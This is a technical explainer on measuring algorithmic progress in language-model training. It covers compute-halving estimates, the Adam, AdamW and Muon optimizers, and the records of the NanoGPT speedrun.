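For example, if g_N were 0 and g_D were 1.11 per year, T would be 0.62 years, or 7.5 months. They set the floor E to zero in most versions of the formula because the data were too noisy to estimate it, and report that this made little difference to the halving time.

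Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 6.1 months, with a 90% interval from 3.3 to 11.3. Pooling the results of different versions gave 7.5 months, with an interval from 1.7 to 22.5. The headline estimate of "approximately every 8 months", with a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months, comes from these pooled results. The first version of the paper, from March 2024, gave 8.4 months, which later papers still quote.

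If the compute needed for training halves every T months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year. A halving time of eight months means a 2.8-fold reduction per year, 22 months means 1.5-fold and two months means 64-fold.

The often-quoted factor of 22,000 covers the nine years from 2014 to 2023. The dataset begins in 2012, but the earliest model with known training compute dates from 2014. At one halving every 7.5 months, nine years give 14.4 halvings, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues describe the factor as covering ten years.

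Nobody has observed a gain of this size. Ho and colleagues found no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, and they call the calculation a naive extrapolation. Compounding also magnifies the uncertainty. Over nine years, a halving time of 22.5 months gives a 28-fold gain, while 1.7 months gives a gain of about 10¹⁹-fold. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fastest rates in their interval.

### Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

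The share of progress due to algorithms depends on the order in which the changes are counted. Suppose more compute alone would lower the loss from 4.0 to 3.0, better algorithms alone would lower it to 3.6, and both together would lower it to 2.8. Compute then contributes 1.0 if counted first and 0.8 if counted second, while algorithms contribute 0.4 if counted first and 0.2 if counted second. The Shapley value averages each contribution over all possible orders, which gives 0.9 for compute and 0.3 for algorithms, or 75% and 25% of the total reduction.

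Ho and colleagues used this method to compare pairs of models. They summarise the result as 60–95% of the improvement coming from scale and 5–40% from algorithms, although one early pair falls slightly outside that range:

| From | To | More parameters | More data | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 16.9% | 40.4% | 43.8% |
| LSTM, 2016 | Transformer, 2018 | 82.6% | 0.0% | 17.9% |
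| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 50.2% | 26.0% | 24.4% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 63.1% | 29.7% | 7.4% |

(Rounding keeps the rows from adding up to exactly 100%.)

Algorithms account for a smaller share of the gains among later models because developers were increasing their compute even faster, by roughly a million-fold between 2014 and 2023. When Ho and colleagues allowed the rate of algorithmic progress to change in a particular year, they found no clear slowdown after the transformer arrived.

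One estimate of the transformer's value comes from adding a term to the loss formula that lowers every transformer's loss by the same percentage. The best fit was 5.4%. At 10²⁵ FLOPs, this is equivalent to 9.6 times more compute (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5), or about two years of algorithmic progress at the estimated rate.

The two figures together imply a very flat curve, with an exponent of about 0.025. The estimated gain, 8.4-fold at 10²² FLOPs, changes little with scale, largely because the formula gives every transformer the same percentage advantage.

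### Estimates from benchmarks

Few developers still report results on WikiText, so later studies used benchmarks. No single benchmark covers many years of progress, because models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assigned each model a number for capability and each benchmark a number for difficulty, choosing the values that best predicted the scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with a different scale.

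They then assumed that a model's capability depends on its training compute F as follows:

capability = k·ln F + b

Here k measures the benefit of more compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. k was estimated from models of different sizes that shared a training recipe, which was possible for only three families, all from Meta. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, per year. Estimates of this factor ranged from 1 to 50.

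The range is wide mainly because k affects the estimate in two ways. When k is lower, algorithms account for more of the rise in capability, and each unit of that rise is equivalent to a larger increase in compute. Suppose the capability of the best models rises by 0.55 units a year, as Ho, Denain and colleagues found, while their compute grows 4.5-fold. If k is 0.168, compute accounts for 0.25 of the rise and algorithms for the other 0.30, which is equivalent to a sixfold saving in compute. If k is 0.12, as in the Llama 3.1 family, algorithms account for 0.37 and the saving is about 22-fold. If k is 0.20, as in Llama 2, the saving is 3.5-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

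Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used many more models but only one main benchmark, the exam-style MMLU-Pro. Their data cover 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted a formula for the log-odds of a correct answer, with separate terms for training compute, release period and developer, and attributed what it left unexplained to the individual model.

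Ten times more compute raised the log-odds of a model's score by 0.79. Progress shared by the whole field was equivalent to 7.5 times more compute, enough to raise a score of 30% to about 46%. This gain covers the whole study, and the midpoints of its first and last release periods are about 20 months apart, so the yearly gain is about 3.5-fold.

The estimate of 7.5 excludes advantages specific to one developer. Mertens and colleagues estimated that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. After adjusting for developer and release period, they found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were still 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Some of these differences may come from distillation, because the compute figures exclude the training of teacher models.

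Progress also looks very different for the best models and for small ones. The top model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the study period, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to scale. But the least compute any model needed to score 15%, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. Both reductions compare the most efficient models at each date, so they include developers' own advantages and the peculiarities of single models.

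### The price of running a model

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of using models, not the cost of training them. They used data from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token. Among models with the best combinations of price and performance, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold per year.

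Prices can also fall because of competition or better chips. To reduce the effect of competition, they looked only at open-weight models, which should sell at close to cost because any company can host them. They then divided the fall in these models' prices by the fall in hardware prices. This left a saving of about threefold per year, which they attribute to algorithms, broadly defined to include better data and distillation.

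Here too, the rate depends on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, prices fell 31-fold per year for the highest-scoring group of models and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. (These two rates include closed models, and are not adjusted for hardware.)

### Where the method can fail

All these formulas rest on the assumption that a year of progress multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale. If newer methods help large models more than small ones, there is no single rate, and an estimate based on large models will overstate the gain for a developer with little compute. Gundlach and colleagues suggest, based on experiments, that the total gain at 10¹⁶ FLOPs may be only 20-fold.

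Ho and colleagues tested versions of their formula in which the exponents changed over time. These predicted held-out results almost as well as the preferred version, with an R² between 0.88 and 0.91 against about 0.91, so the data are too weak to rule out gains that depend on scale. Ho and colleagues also warn that their work is not compelling evidence that modern methods could make an extremely small model perform like a much larger one.

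A different error comes from counting better data as better algorithms. If developers clean their text so that a model learns twice as much from each token, effective data doubles, just as it would if a better algorithm let the model learn twice as much from the old text. In Ho and colleagues' preferred formula, nearly all the algorithmic progress appears in the data term rather than the parameter term, so cleaner text could account for a large part of their estimate. Patel and Han's experiments, in which better data gave a larger gain than better recipes, make this more plausible.

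The effects of time and compute are also hard to separate because both increased together. If every developer's compute had doubled exactly every six months, a model's compute could be calculated from its date, and any division of credit between the two would fit the results equally well. The useful evidence comes from exceptions, such as recent models trained with little compute. There are few such exceptions from the earlier years, and data before 2017 are sparse. When Ho and colleagues left out the transformers, too few models remained to establish that there had been any algorithmic progress.

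In an appendix, Ho and colleagues avoid most of these assumptions by looking directly for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a large transformer from 2019, halved every 11.7 months. The compute needed to match ALiBi, a later model, halved every 16.6 months. These rates amount to savings of 2.0-fold and 1.7-fold per year, well below the headline rate but within its interval. Each comparison uses only a handful of models, and their developers may not have been trying to save compute. Still, the results give some reason to suspect that the fitted rate is somewhat too fast.

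### Similar rates for different quantities

| Study | What stays fixed | Yearly saving | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7 | not given |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | ImageNet accuracy | 2.5 | 1.4–10 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on WikiText and Penn Treebank | 3.0 | 1.4–130 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 |
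| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro score, shared progress only | 3.5 | not given |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score, cost of use | 3 | 1.5–6.8 |

Three of these estimates are close to threefold, but they measure different things, so they don't confirm one another. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues covers pretraining and excludes post-training. The benchmark scores that Mertens and colleagues used also reflect post-training, and their 3.5-fold rate leaves out developers' own advantages. The threefold saving in *The Price of Progress* is for running a model, and a developer can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training, as Meta did with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

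*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combined four estimates, three from training and one from the price of use, to forecast whether AI research could accelerate itself. The combined estimate was a saving of about 2.5-fold per year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli found that this rate contributed more to the forecast's uncertainty than all the other inputs together, and that sources disagree about it by a factor of ten. More benchmark scores would remove only part of that disagreement, because some of it comes from differences in what the studies measure.

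## 2014–2026: the Adam optimizer, its challengers and Muon

The optimizer is one of the easiest parts of training to replace, because a researcher can change it, keep the architecture and data the same, and compare the losses. Yet for about ten years most developers of large networks used Adam or its variant AdamW, while other researchers published many alternatives, often reporting that theirs were twice as fast. Muon is the only alternative that has since spread widely. It seems to save compute, but probably less than the twofold saving reported in 2025.

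### Momentum, Adam and AdamW

In plain gradient descent, each step depends only on the gradient from the latest batch of text, which is a noisy estimate. The loss may also be very sensitive to some weights and barely sensitive to others, so a learning rate that is safe for the sensitive weights is slow for the rest. Momentum replaces the latest gradient with a running average of recent ones:

m_t = β·m_{t−1} + (1 − β)·g_t

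w_t = w_{t−1} − η·m_t

With β = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten steps. If a weight keeps overshooting, so that its gradient alternates between +1 and −1, the average ends up switching between about +0.05 and −0.05, and the weight hardly moves. If the gradient stays at 1, the average approaches 1 and the weight takes full-sized steps.

Momentum still uses one learning rate for all weights, although their gradients can differ in size by factors of thousands. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba addressed this in 2014 with Adam, which keeps a second average, of the squared gradient:

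m_t = β₁·m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁)·g_t

v_t = β₂·v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)·g_t²

m̂_t = m_t/(1 − β₁^t) and v̂_t = v_t/(1 − β₂^t)

w_t = w_{t−1} − η·m̂_t/(√v̂_t + ε)

The average m gives the direction of the step, and √v measures how large the weight's gradients usually are. Because Adam divides m by √v, a weight with steady gradients of 0.001 moves as far per step as one with steady gradients of 10, about η. The third line corrects for both averages starting at zero. Without it, the first step would be about three times too large with the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero.

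AdamW, by Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter, changes how Adam handles weight decay, the practice of shrinking all weights slightly at each step. The older method added a penalty for large weights to the loss. In Adam, the gradient of that penalty also gets divided by √v, so the weights with the largest gradients shrink the least, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate term:

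w_t = (1 − ηλ)·w_{t−1} − η·m̂_t/(√v̂_t + ε)

Here λ sets the strength of the decay and is often 0.1.

AdamW stores two extra numbers for every weight, but it updates each weight independently, so a developer can divide the work among thousands of chips in any convenient way. *Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026) attributes much of AdamW's long dominance to this convenience and to familiarity, since engineers know how it behaves and can start from years of published settings. A replacement has to be enough of an improvement to justify giving up these advantages.

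### Many claims of a twofold speedup

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten optimizers with the speedups over AdamW that their inventors reported. Eight, including Sophia, MARS and Muon, were reported to be twice as fast as AdamW, one three times as fast, and SOAP 1.4 times as fast. Almost none of the ten had reached large-scale use.

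The most common explanation is that the inventors compared a carefully tuned new method with a poorly tuned AdamW. Several papers took their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, which uses a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for a model with about 100 million parameters. Wen and colleagues found that a better learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer that only matched a well-tuned AdamW could therefore have looked up to twice as fast when compared with the GPT-3 recipe.

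Tuning the baseline's learning rate does not guarantee a fair comparison. Sophia's inventors tuned AdamW's, but their software did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would otherwise have been. With properly shuffled text, Sophia gave no significant speedup for models under 500 million parameters. Using identical settings for both optimizers can also make a comparison unfair. The optimizer Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW, so a shared value handicaps one of them.

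Comparisons partway through training can also mislead, because an optimizer that leads halfway through can finish behind. Some optimizers lower the loss quickly at first and then level off, and the loss curves may cross several times as the learning rate falls.

This was already known before 2025. Schmidt and colleagues concluded in 2021, after re-evaluating optimizers, that unequal tuning could account for most of the claimed speedups. In 2023, Kaddour and colleagues found that a well-tuned AdamW remained competitive. Wen and colleagues write that fair tuning was still the exception. Inventors have an incentive to tune their new method and much less reason to spend weeks improving the old one. varunneal quotes Keller Jordan, who led the development of Muon, as saying, "I only trust speedruns." Speedruns are contests to train a model fastest, so competitors also benefit from tuning the old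 method.

### How Muon works

Muon first drew attention in late 2024 in a contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) reported in *Muon* that it had over 30% "extra sample efficiency", meaning it reached the same loss with about a quarter less data, and that it added under 3% to the running time.

Adam treats a matrix of weights as a list of unrelated numbers. Muon updates the matrix W as a whole, using its matrix of gradients G:

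M_t = μ·M_{t−1} + G_t

O_t = orthogonalize(M_t)

W_t = W_{t−1} − η·O_t

The first line is ordinary momentum, usually with μ = 0.95. The second line relies on the fact that any matrix can be split into directions, each pairing an input pattern with an output pattern. The strength of a direction is called its singular value. The split is written M = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V and U are the input and output patterns, and Σ contains the singular values. Orthogonalization keeps the patterns and sets every singular value to one, so O = UVᵀ.

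Suppose M has the rows (5.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 5.5). It turns the vector (1, 1) into (10, 10) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 10 and 1. A plain momentum step would change the layer's response to (1, 1) ten times as much as its response to (1, −1). Exact orthogonalization turns M into the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which changes both responses equally. (For most matrices the result is a less simple rotation or reflection.)

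If M were the first gradient of the run, Adam would move all four weights by the same amount, because it divides each entry by its own size. The update would have the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), with singular values of 2 and 0, so the weaker direction would get no update.

Computing U and V exactly is slow, so Muon approximates the result with Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. The program divides M by its overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and then repeats the following step five times:

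X ← a·X + b·(XXᵀ)X + c·(XXᵀ)²X

with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. Each step leaves the patterns alone and replaces every singular value x with ax + bx³ + cx⁵. In the example, the two singular values change as follows:

| | Stronger direction | Weaker direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original matrix | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| After division by its size | 0.995 | 0.100 | 10 |
| After step 1 | 0.705 | 0.338 | 2.1 |
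| After step 2 | 1.109 | 0.989 | 1.1 |
| After step 3 | 0.715 | 0.710 | 1.0 |
| After step 4 | 1.097 | 1.103 | 1.0 |
| After step 5 | 0.702 | 0.709 | 1.0 |

The values never settle at exactly one, because Jordan's team chose the constants to raise small singular values quickly. Very weak directions still remain weak, because each step multiplies a tiny singular value by at most about 3.44. One that starts at 0.0001 reaches only about 0.05.

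Developers apply Muon to the large matrices inside the attention and feed-forward layers. They usually use AdamW for the embeddings, the output layer and the small vectors of normalization parameters. A row of the embedding table, for example, gets a gradient only when its token appears in the batch, so there is less reason to expect one update rule to suit the whole matrix.

Muon adds little arithmetic. For an n × n matrix, five Newton–Schulz steps take about 30n³ FLOPs, while training that matrix on a batch of B tokens takes 6n²B, so the added fraction is 5n/B. For Llama 3 405B, with n = 16,384 and batches of 16 million tokens, this would be 0.5%. *Dion* (2025) warns that the true overhead can be higher, because existing software repeated the calculation on many chips. In later tests by NVIDIA, switching to Muon reduced each chip's rate of useful work by about 2% for Kimi K2, a model from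 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and by 4% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

### Old ingredients

Muon's mathematics was not new. Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, keeps running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG and uses them to rescale the gradient. If it used only the current gradient, its update would be

(GGᵀ)^(−1/4)·G·(GᵀG)^(−1/4) = UVᵀ

which is Muon's update without momentum. In 2022 Mark Tuddenham and colleagues came even closer, with an optimizer that orthogonalized each gradient and then averaged the results. In their own best set-up, a well-tuned SGD with momentum beat it. Muon averages first and orthogonalizes afterwards, with a much faster approximation. It would have been hard to predict from the 2022 result that reversing the two operations was worth trying.

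Researchers still don't fully agree on why orthogonalization helps. A common explanation is that a few directions dominate the gradients, while the weaker ones carry information about rarer patterns in the text. Experiments at Moonshot give this some support, since more than 90% of the weight matrices in a model trained with Muon had more evenly spread singular values than their counterparts in a matching model trained with AdamW. In *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026), the loss of 100-million-parameter language models fell faster with extra data under Muon than under SGD. But SGD performs poorly on transformers, so that experiment provides little evidence about Muon's advantage over AdamW.

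### Moonshot's estimate of a twofold gain

Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, tested whether Muon worked for larger models. At first its advantage faded as they used more parameters and text, because some weights kept growing. They fixed this by adding AdamW's weight decay. When they trained an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, the original Muon reduced the loss faster early on, but Muon with weight decay reached a lower loss than both the original and AdamW.

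They also corrected the size of the updates. If an orthogonalized matrix has A rows and B columns, with A at least as large as B, it has B singular values of one, so its squared entries add up to B. It has A·B entries, which makes their root-mean-square size √(1/A). Large matrices therefore get smaller changes per weight. To cancel this, Liu and colleagues multiplied each update by the square root of the longer side, and by 0.2 to match the typical size of AdamW's updates:

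W_t = W_{t−1} − η·(0.2·√max(A,B)·O_t + λ·W_{t−1})

With this version, a developer can reuse the learning rate and weight decay already chosen for AdamW.

They then trained five models, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, with each optimizer. They searched for good AdamW settings and reused them for Muon. The fitted losses were 2.608·C^(−0.054) for AdamW and 2.506·C^(−0.052) for Muon, where C is training compute. Muon needed about 52% of the compute to match AdamW's loss.

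AdamW's exponent is slightly larger, so the fitted advantage shrinks by about 8% for each tenfold rise in compute. Extrapolated to 10²⁴ FLOPs, the curves give a gain of about 1.5-fold instead of twofold. This figure is rough, since rounding in the published exponents could put it anywhere from 1.2 to 1.8.

Finally, they trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters that uses 3 billion per token. After 1.2 trillion tokens, they compared it with an otherwise identical model trained with AdamW. Moonlight scored 37.2 against 29.3 on the programming test HumanEval, and 19.8 against 16.1 on the mathematics test MATH. The two were almost level on MMLU, at 60.4 and 60.2, and the AdamW model was ahead on the reasoning test BBH. But the learning rate had not yet fallen to its final value in either run, and such midway comparisons can mislead.

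Muon's benefit over Adam also depends on the later stages of training. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, another developer's pretrained model, with each optimizer and found that Muon did no better.

### Smaller gains against a well-tuned AdamW

Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using between one and eight times the Chinchilla amount of text. For the smaller models, they changed one setting at a time, kept each change that lowered the final loss, and repeated this until no change helped. They then used the trend in the best settings to predict good settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models. A full search for AdamW at that size improved the loss by no more than 0.003, so its predicted settings were close to the best.

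Speedups here were calculated like compute-equivalent gains, but in training tokens instead of FLOPs. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and SOAP, all worked on whole matrices. Their advantage fell from 1.3–1.4-fold in the smallest models to about 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters, where Muon's average benchmark score was no better than AdamW's. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

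Muon's rank also depended on how much text the models trained on per parameter. It was the best optimizer at the Chinchilla ratio, but SOAP overtook it at eight or more times that ratio. This matters in practice because developers usually train far past the Chinchilla ratio.

### Reconciling the results

Tuning probably explains part of the gap between twofold and 1.1-fold. Liu and colleagues at Moonshot trained their 545-million-parameter AdamW model with a learning rate of 0.0009, whereas Wen and colleagues generally found values of 0.004 to 0.008 best for models of about that size. This makes it more likely that the real gain was less than twofold, but it doesn't prove that Moonshot's baseline was weak, because the models and batch sizes differed.

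Weight decay may explain why the gain shrank. A transformer rescales the signals between its layers, so doubling all the weights in a matrix often barely changes the loss. The loss depends mainly on the matrix's direction, meaning the proportions between its weights. An update of a given size changes the direction less when the weights are larger, so weight decay affects learning by controlling how large the weights get.

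The effect can be estimated with a simple model. Suppose the matrix has length R (the square root of its summed squared entries) and each update has length ηU and points in a random direction. Decay removes about 2ηλR² from the squared length at each step, and the update adds η²U². These balance when

R = U·√(η/2λ)

and each step then turns the matrix by about ηU/R = √(2ηλ) radians. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, this is about 0.8 degrees. Until the balance is reached, however, the angle depends on how large the matrix happens to be.

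Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, replaced this indirect control with Hyperball, which fixes the length of each matrix and the length of each update relative to it. In 1.2-billion-parameter models, Muon with ordinary weight decay was again only about 10% faster than AdamW. With Hyperball it was 20–30% faster, and the advantage grew with longer training. In an 8-billion-parameter model, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's, although the team chose the settings for both runs by hand.

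So the decline in the 2025 results was at least partly due to how developers combined Muon with weight decay. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) attributes Hyperball's behaviour to a higher effective learning rate early in training. If that is right, a better learning-rate schedule might give some of the same gain without keeping the size of the weights constant.

*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) found that AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach the same loss, and 2.01 times as much as a variant that separates the size and direction of the weights. The scaling exponents were nearly equal, at about 0.05, which implies that the gains did not decline as compute increased over the range tested.

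Batch size also matters. In a similar comparison in 2025, Semenov and colleagues found that MARS and another optimizer, AdEMAMix, beat Muon. Their most thorough tests used batches of at most 100,000 tokens, whereas Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, and both winning methods are designed to average out noise. Large developers use batches of many millions of tokens, which should favour Muon.

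For models of around a billion parameters, most of this evidence fits a 1.1- to 1.5-fold gain over a well-tuned AdamW better than a twofold gain.

### Larger tests and adoption in 2026

Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, ran much larger comparisons at NVIDIA. They trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on 1 to 3 trillion tokens. To save compute, they matched the size of each optimizer's updates instead of tuning every learning rate separately. One of the models had 30 billion parameters, of which it used 3 billion per token, and trained on 3 trillion tokens:

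| Tokens per batch | AdamW, 25 million | Muon, 25 million | Muon, 50 million | Muon, 75 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 74.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.5 | 58.2 | 56.8 | 55.6 |
| Programming, average | 62.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics, average | 79.7 | 82.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 |
| Common sense, average | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 82.6 |

At the same batch size, Muon had a lower training loss than AdamW and was clearly ahead on two of the five measures. It kept most of that lead with batches two or three times as large, while AdamW became unstable as its batches grew. Larger batches don't reduce the total arithmetic, but they let a developer spread each step over more chips and finish sooner. In the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon with doubled batches scored higher than AdamW on programming (63.5 against 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0). An improved version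 of SOAP slightly outperformed Muon in another 30-billion-parameter model.

These results count against the earlier prediction that Muon would fall behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Khona and colleagues compared losses and benchmark scores but did not estimate how much more compute AdamW would have needed to match Muon, so the size of the gain at this scale is unclear.

Muon can lose its advantage on small models when optimizers are compared by training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won every comparison with equal data, but AdamW was ahead on two small language models for equal training time, because Muon's standard software took up more than half of that time. AdamW was also less sensitive to the choice of settings. With one setting drawn at random from each optimizer's list of candidates, the expected shortfall from the best result was 7.5% for AdamW and 13.7%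 for Muon.

Developers of several leading open models have nevertheless switched to Muon. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, with MuonClip, a variant that adds a weight-clipping step to keep training stable. *Musec* (2026) found MuonClip slightly slower than plain Muon in tests on small models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in loss, and also lists DeepSeek-V4 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5 as trained with Muon. The widely used machine-learning library PyTorch now includes Muon with both Jordan's and Moonshot's scaling rules.

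The switch is good evidence that Muon works at the largest scales, but weak evidence for a twofold gain. If Muon slows each training step by only 2–4%, as in NVIDIA's measurements, a developer would benefit from switching even if the overall speedup were only 1.1-fold.

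## 2024–2026: the NanoGPT speedrun

Muon became known through the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Keller Jordan started the contest in 2024, and contestants publish their code and usually a training log with each record. By the autumn of 2026 they had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 39.9 seconds. An entry that October took 6.7 seconds, but it relied on a large lookup table as well as a trained network.

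### The rules

Contestants have to reach a loss of 3.28 or lower (a perplexity of about 27) on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, using eight of Nvidia's H100 processors. The target comes from Andrej Karpathy, who reached it in May 2024 with a copy of the smallest GPT-2. His run, which took 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens, became the first record.

Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, an early-2025 copy of the contest's page, lists only a few restrictions. Contestants can't change the streams of training and test text, though they can choose the batch size and the length of the passages. Because results vary between runs, they have to submit enough runs to show at the 1% significance level that their average loss meets the target. The organisers also banned extra compiler settings, one of which had shortened training by about 3 seconds but added 25 minutes of untimed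 preparation.

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* reports that main-track entries may use about 124 million active parameters per token, counting only the weights that help process that token. A network can therefore include a very large table of extra vectors, as long as it reads only a few rows for each token.

The contest fixes the text, the processors, the target loss and the approximate active size. Contestants can still change the architecture, the number of training tokens and the precision of the arithmetic, so a new record may not come from a better way to train the same network. A second track uses a model with 350 million parameters and a target loss of 2.92.

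### From 45 minutes to 39.9 seconds

The record time fell fifteenfold in the first eight months, to three minutes in January 2025. Much of this improvement came from catching up with published research. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classified the contest's first 77 records with the help of an AI model. Among the first 20, only the Muon record was based mainly on an idea that originated in the contest. The others mostly applied or adapted known techniques, such as rotary embeddings, which encode word order by rotating vectors.

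The record then stayed near three minutes until July 2025, and some observers thought the contest was finished. Over the next three months the record fell by another 20%. Most of the new ideas came from one contestant, who described them in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025). This person did not work in AI and had been studying language models in their spare time for six months. At first they tried to predict which ideas would work, but they made faster progress by testing any idea that seemed plausible.

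By March 2026 the record time was 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than the baseline. METR attributes a 6.7-fold gain to techniques that contestants imported directly, 3.0-fold to techniques they adapted and 1.6-fold to ideas they invented, which multiply to roughly the total. The share of new ideas rose over time, and a third of the records after the first 20 introduced a new idea.

Many of the useful ideas were also fairly obvious. METR attributes about 21-fold of the 31-fold gain to changes it rated shallow or moderate. For example, one contestant cut the record from 7.2 to 5.0 minutes mainly by switching to FlexAttention, a new PyTorch tool for running attention efficiently. METR's ratings are subjective. The records also leave out failed attempts, so it is unclear how many obvious ideas did not work.

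### What individual changes saved

*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the times before and after every record since January 2025. The examples below come from that list, except the one for Muon, which comes from the contest's page.

| Kind of change | What changed | Record before and after | Saved | Same transformer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | Muon for the large weight matrices | 31.4 → 24.9 min | 390 s | Yes |
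| Optimizer | Cautious weight decay | 138.8 → 137.0 s | 1.8 s | Yes |
| Schedule | Batch size rises during training | 134.9 → 132.2 s | 2.7 s | Yes |
| Order of text | Passages begin where documents begin | 173.8 → 171.8 s | 2.0 s | Yes |
| Auxiliary prediction | Network also predicts later tokens | 122.2 → 119.3 s | 2.9 s | Nearly |
| Architecture | Extra vectors for pairs of tokens | 104.9 → 99.3 s | 5.6 s | No |
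| Architecture | Previous token's vector mixed in | 153.9 → 152.8 s | 1.1 s | No |
| Precision | 8-bit arithmetic in the output layer | 204.0 → 188.5 s | 15.5 s | Nearly |
| Precision | 16-bit calculation of the loss | 149.7 → 149.0 s | 0.7 s | Yes |

Cautious weight decay shrinks a weight only when the optimizer's update is already moving it towards zero, so the decay never opposes the update. The batch-size schedule saves time because the noisy gradients from small batches are accurate enough early in training.

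Contestants reordered the text because, when a training passage starts in the middle of a document, the model has to predict words that depend on sentences it never saw. In the new order, each processor received the openings of at least 16 documents at every step. For the same record, contestants also lengthened the final phase of training, in which the learning rate falls.

With auxiliary prediction, the network predicts tokens further ahead as well as the next one, and the training loss includes both, so each passage provides more information for the gradient. Only the next-token predictions count in the final test. This record also changed when the network stops sharing one table between its input and output layers, a small change to the architecture.

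Of the two architectural changes, the vectors for token pairs saved more time. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion pairs, too many for each to have its own vector, so a formula called a hash function assigns each pair to a row in a smaller table. Unrelated pairs sometimes share a row. The network adds the row's contents to its own vectors, which takes very little arithmetic. In the other change, the network learned to add about 7% of the previous token's vector to the current token's. An attention step can do the same, but much less efficiently.

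Lower precision saves time without reducing the number of operations. An H100 can multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, though rounding errors are larger. The record with the 8-bit output layer also shifted the network's output scores and changed the final learning rate, so not all of the 15.5 seconds saved came from lower precision.

Such bundling makes it hard to assign credit. One record in 2025 cut the time by 5.3 seconds. Its main change, called Backout, lets the network subtract some of its earlier layers' output just before it makes a prediction. The contestant estimated that Backout saved only about 2 seconds. Another 1.5 seconds came from resizing a small list of weights to 64 entries, which ran faster on the eight processors than lists of 56 or 72.

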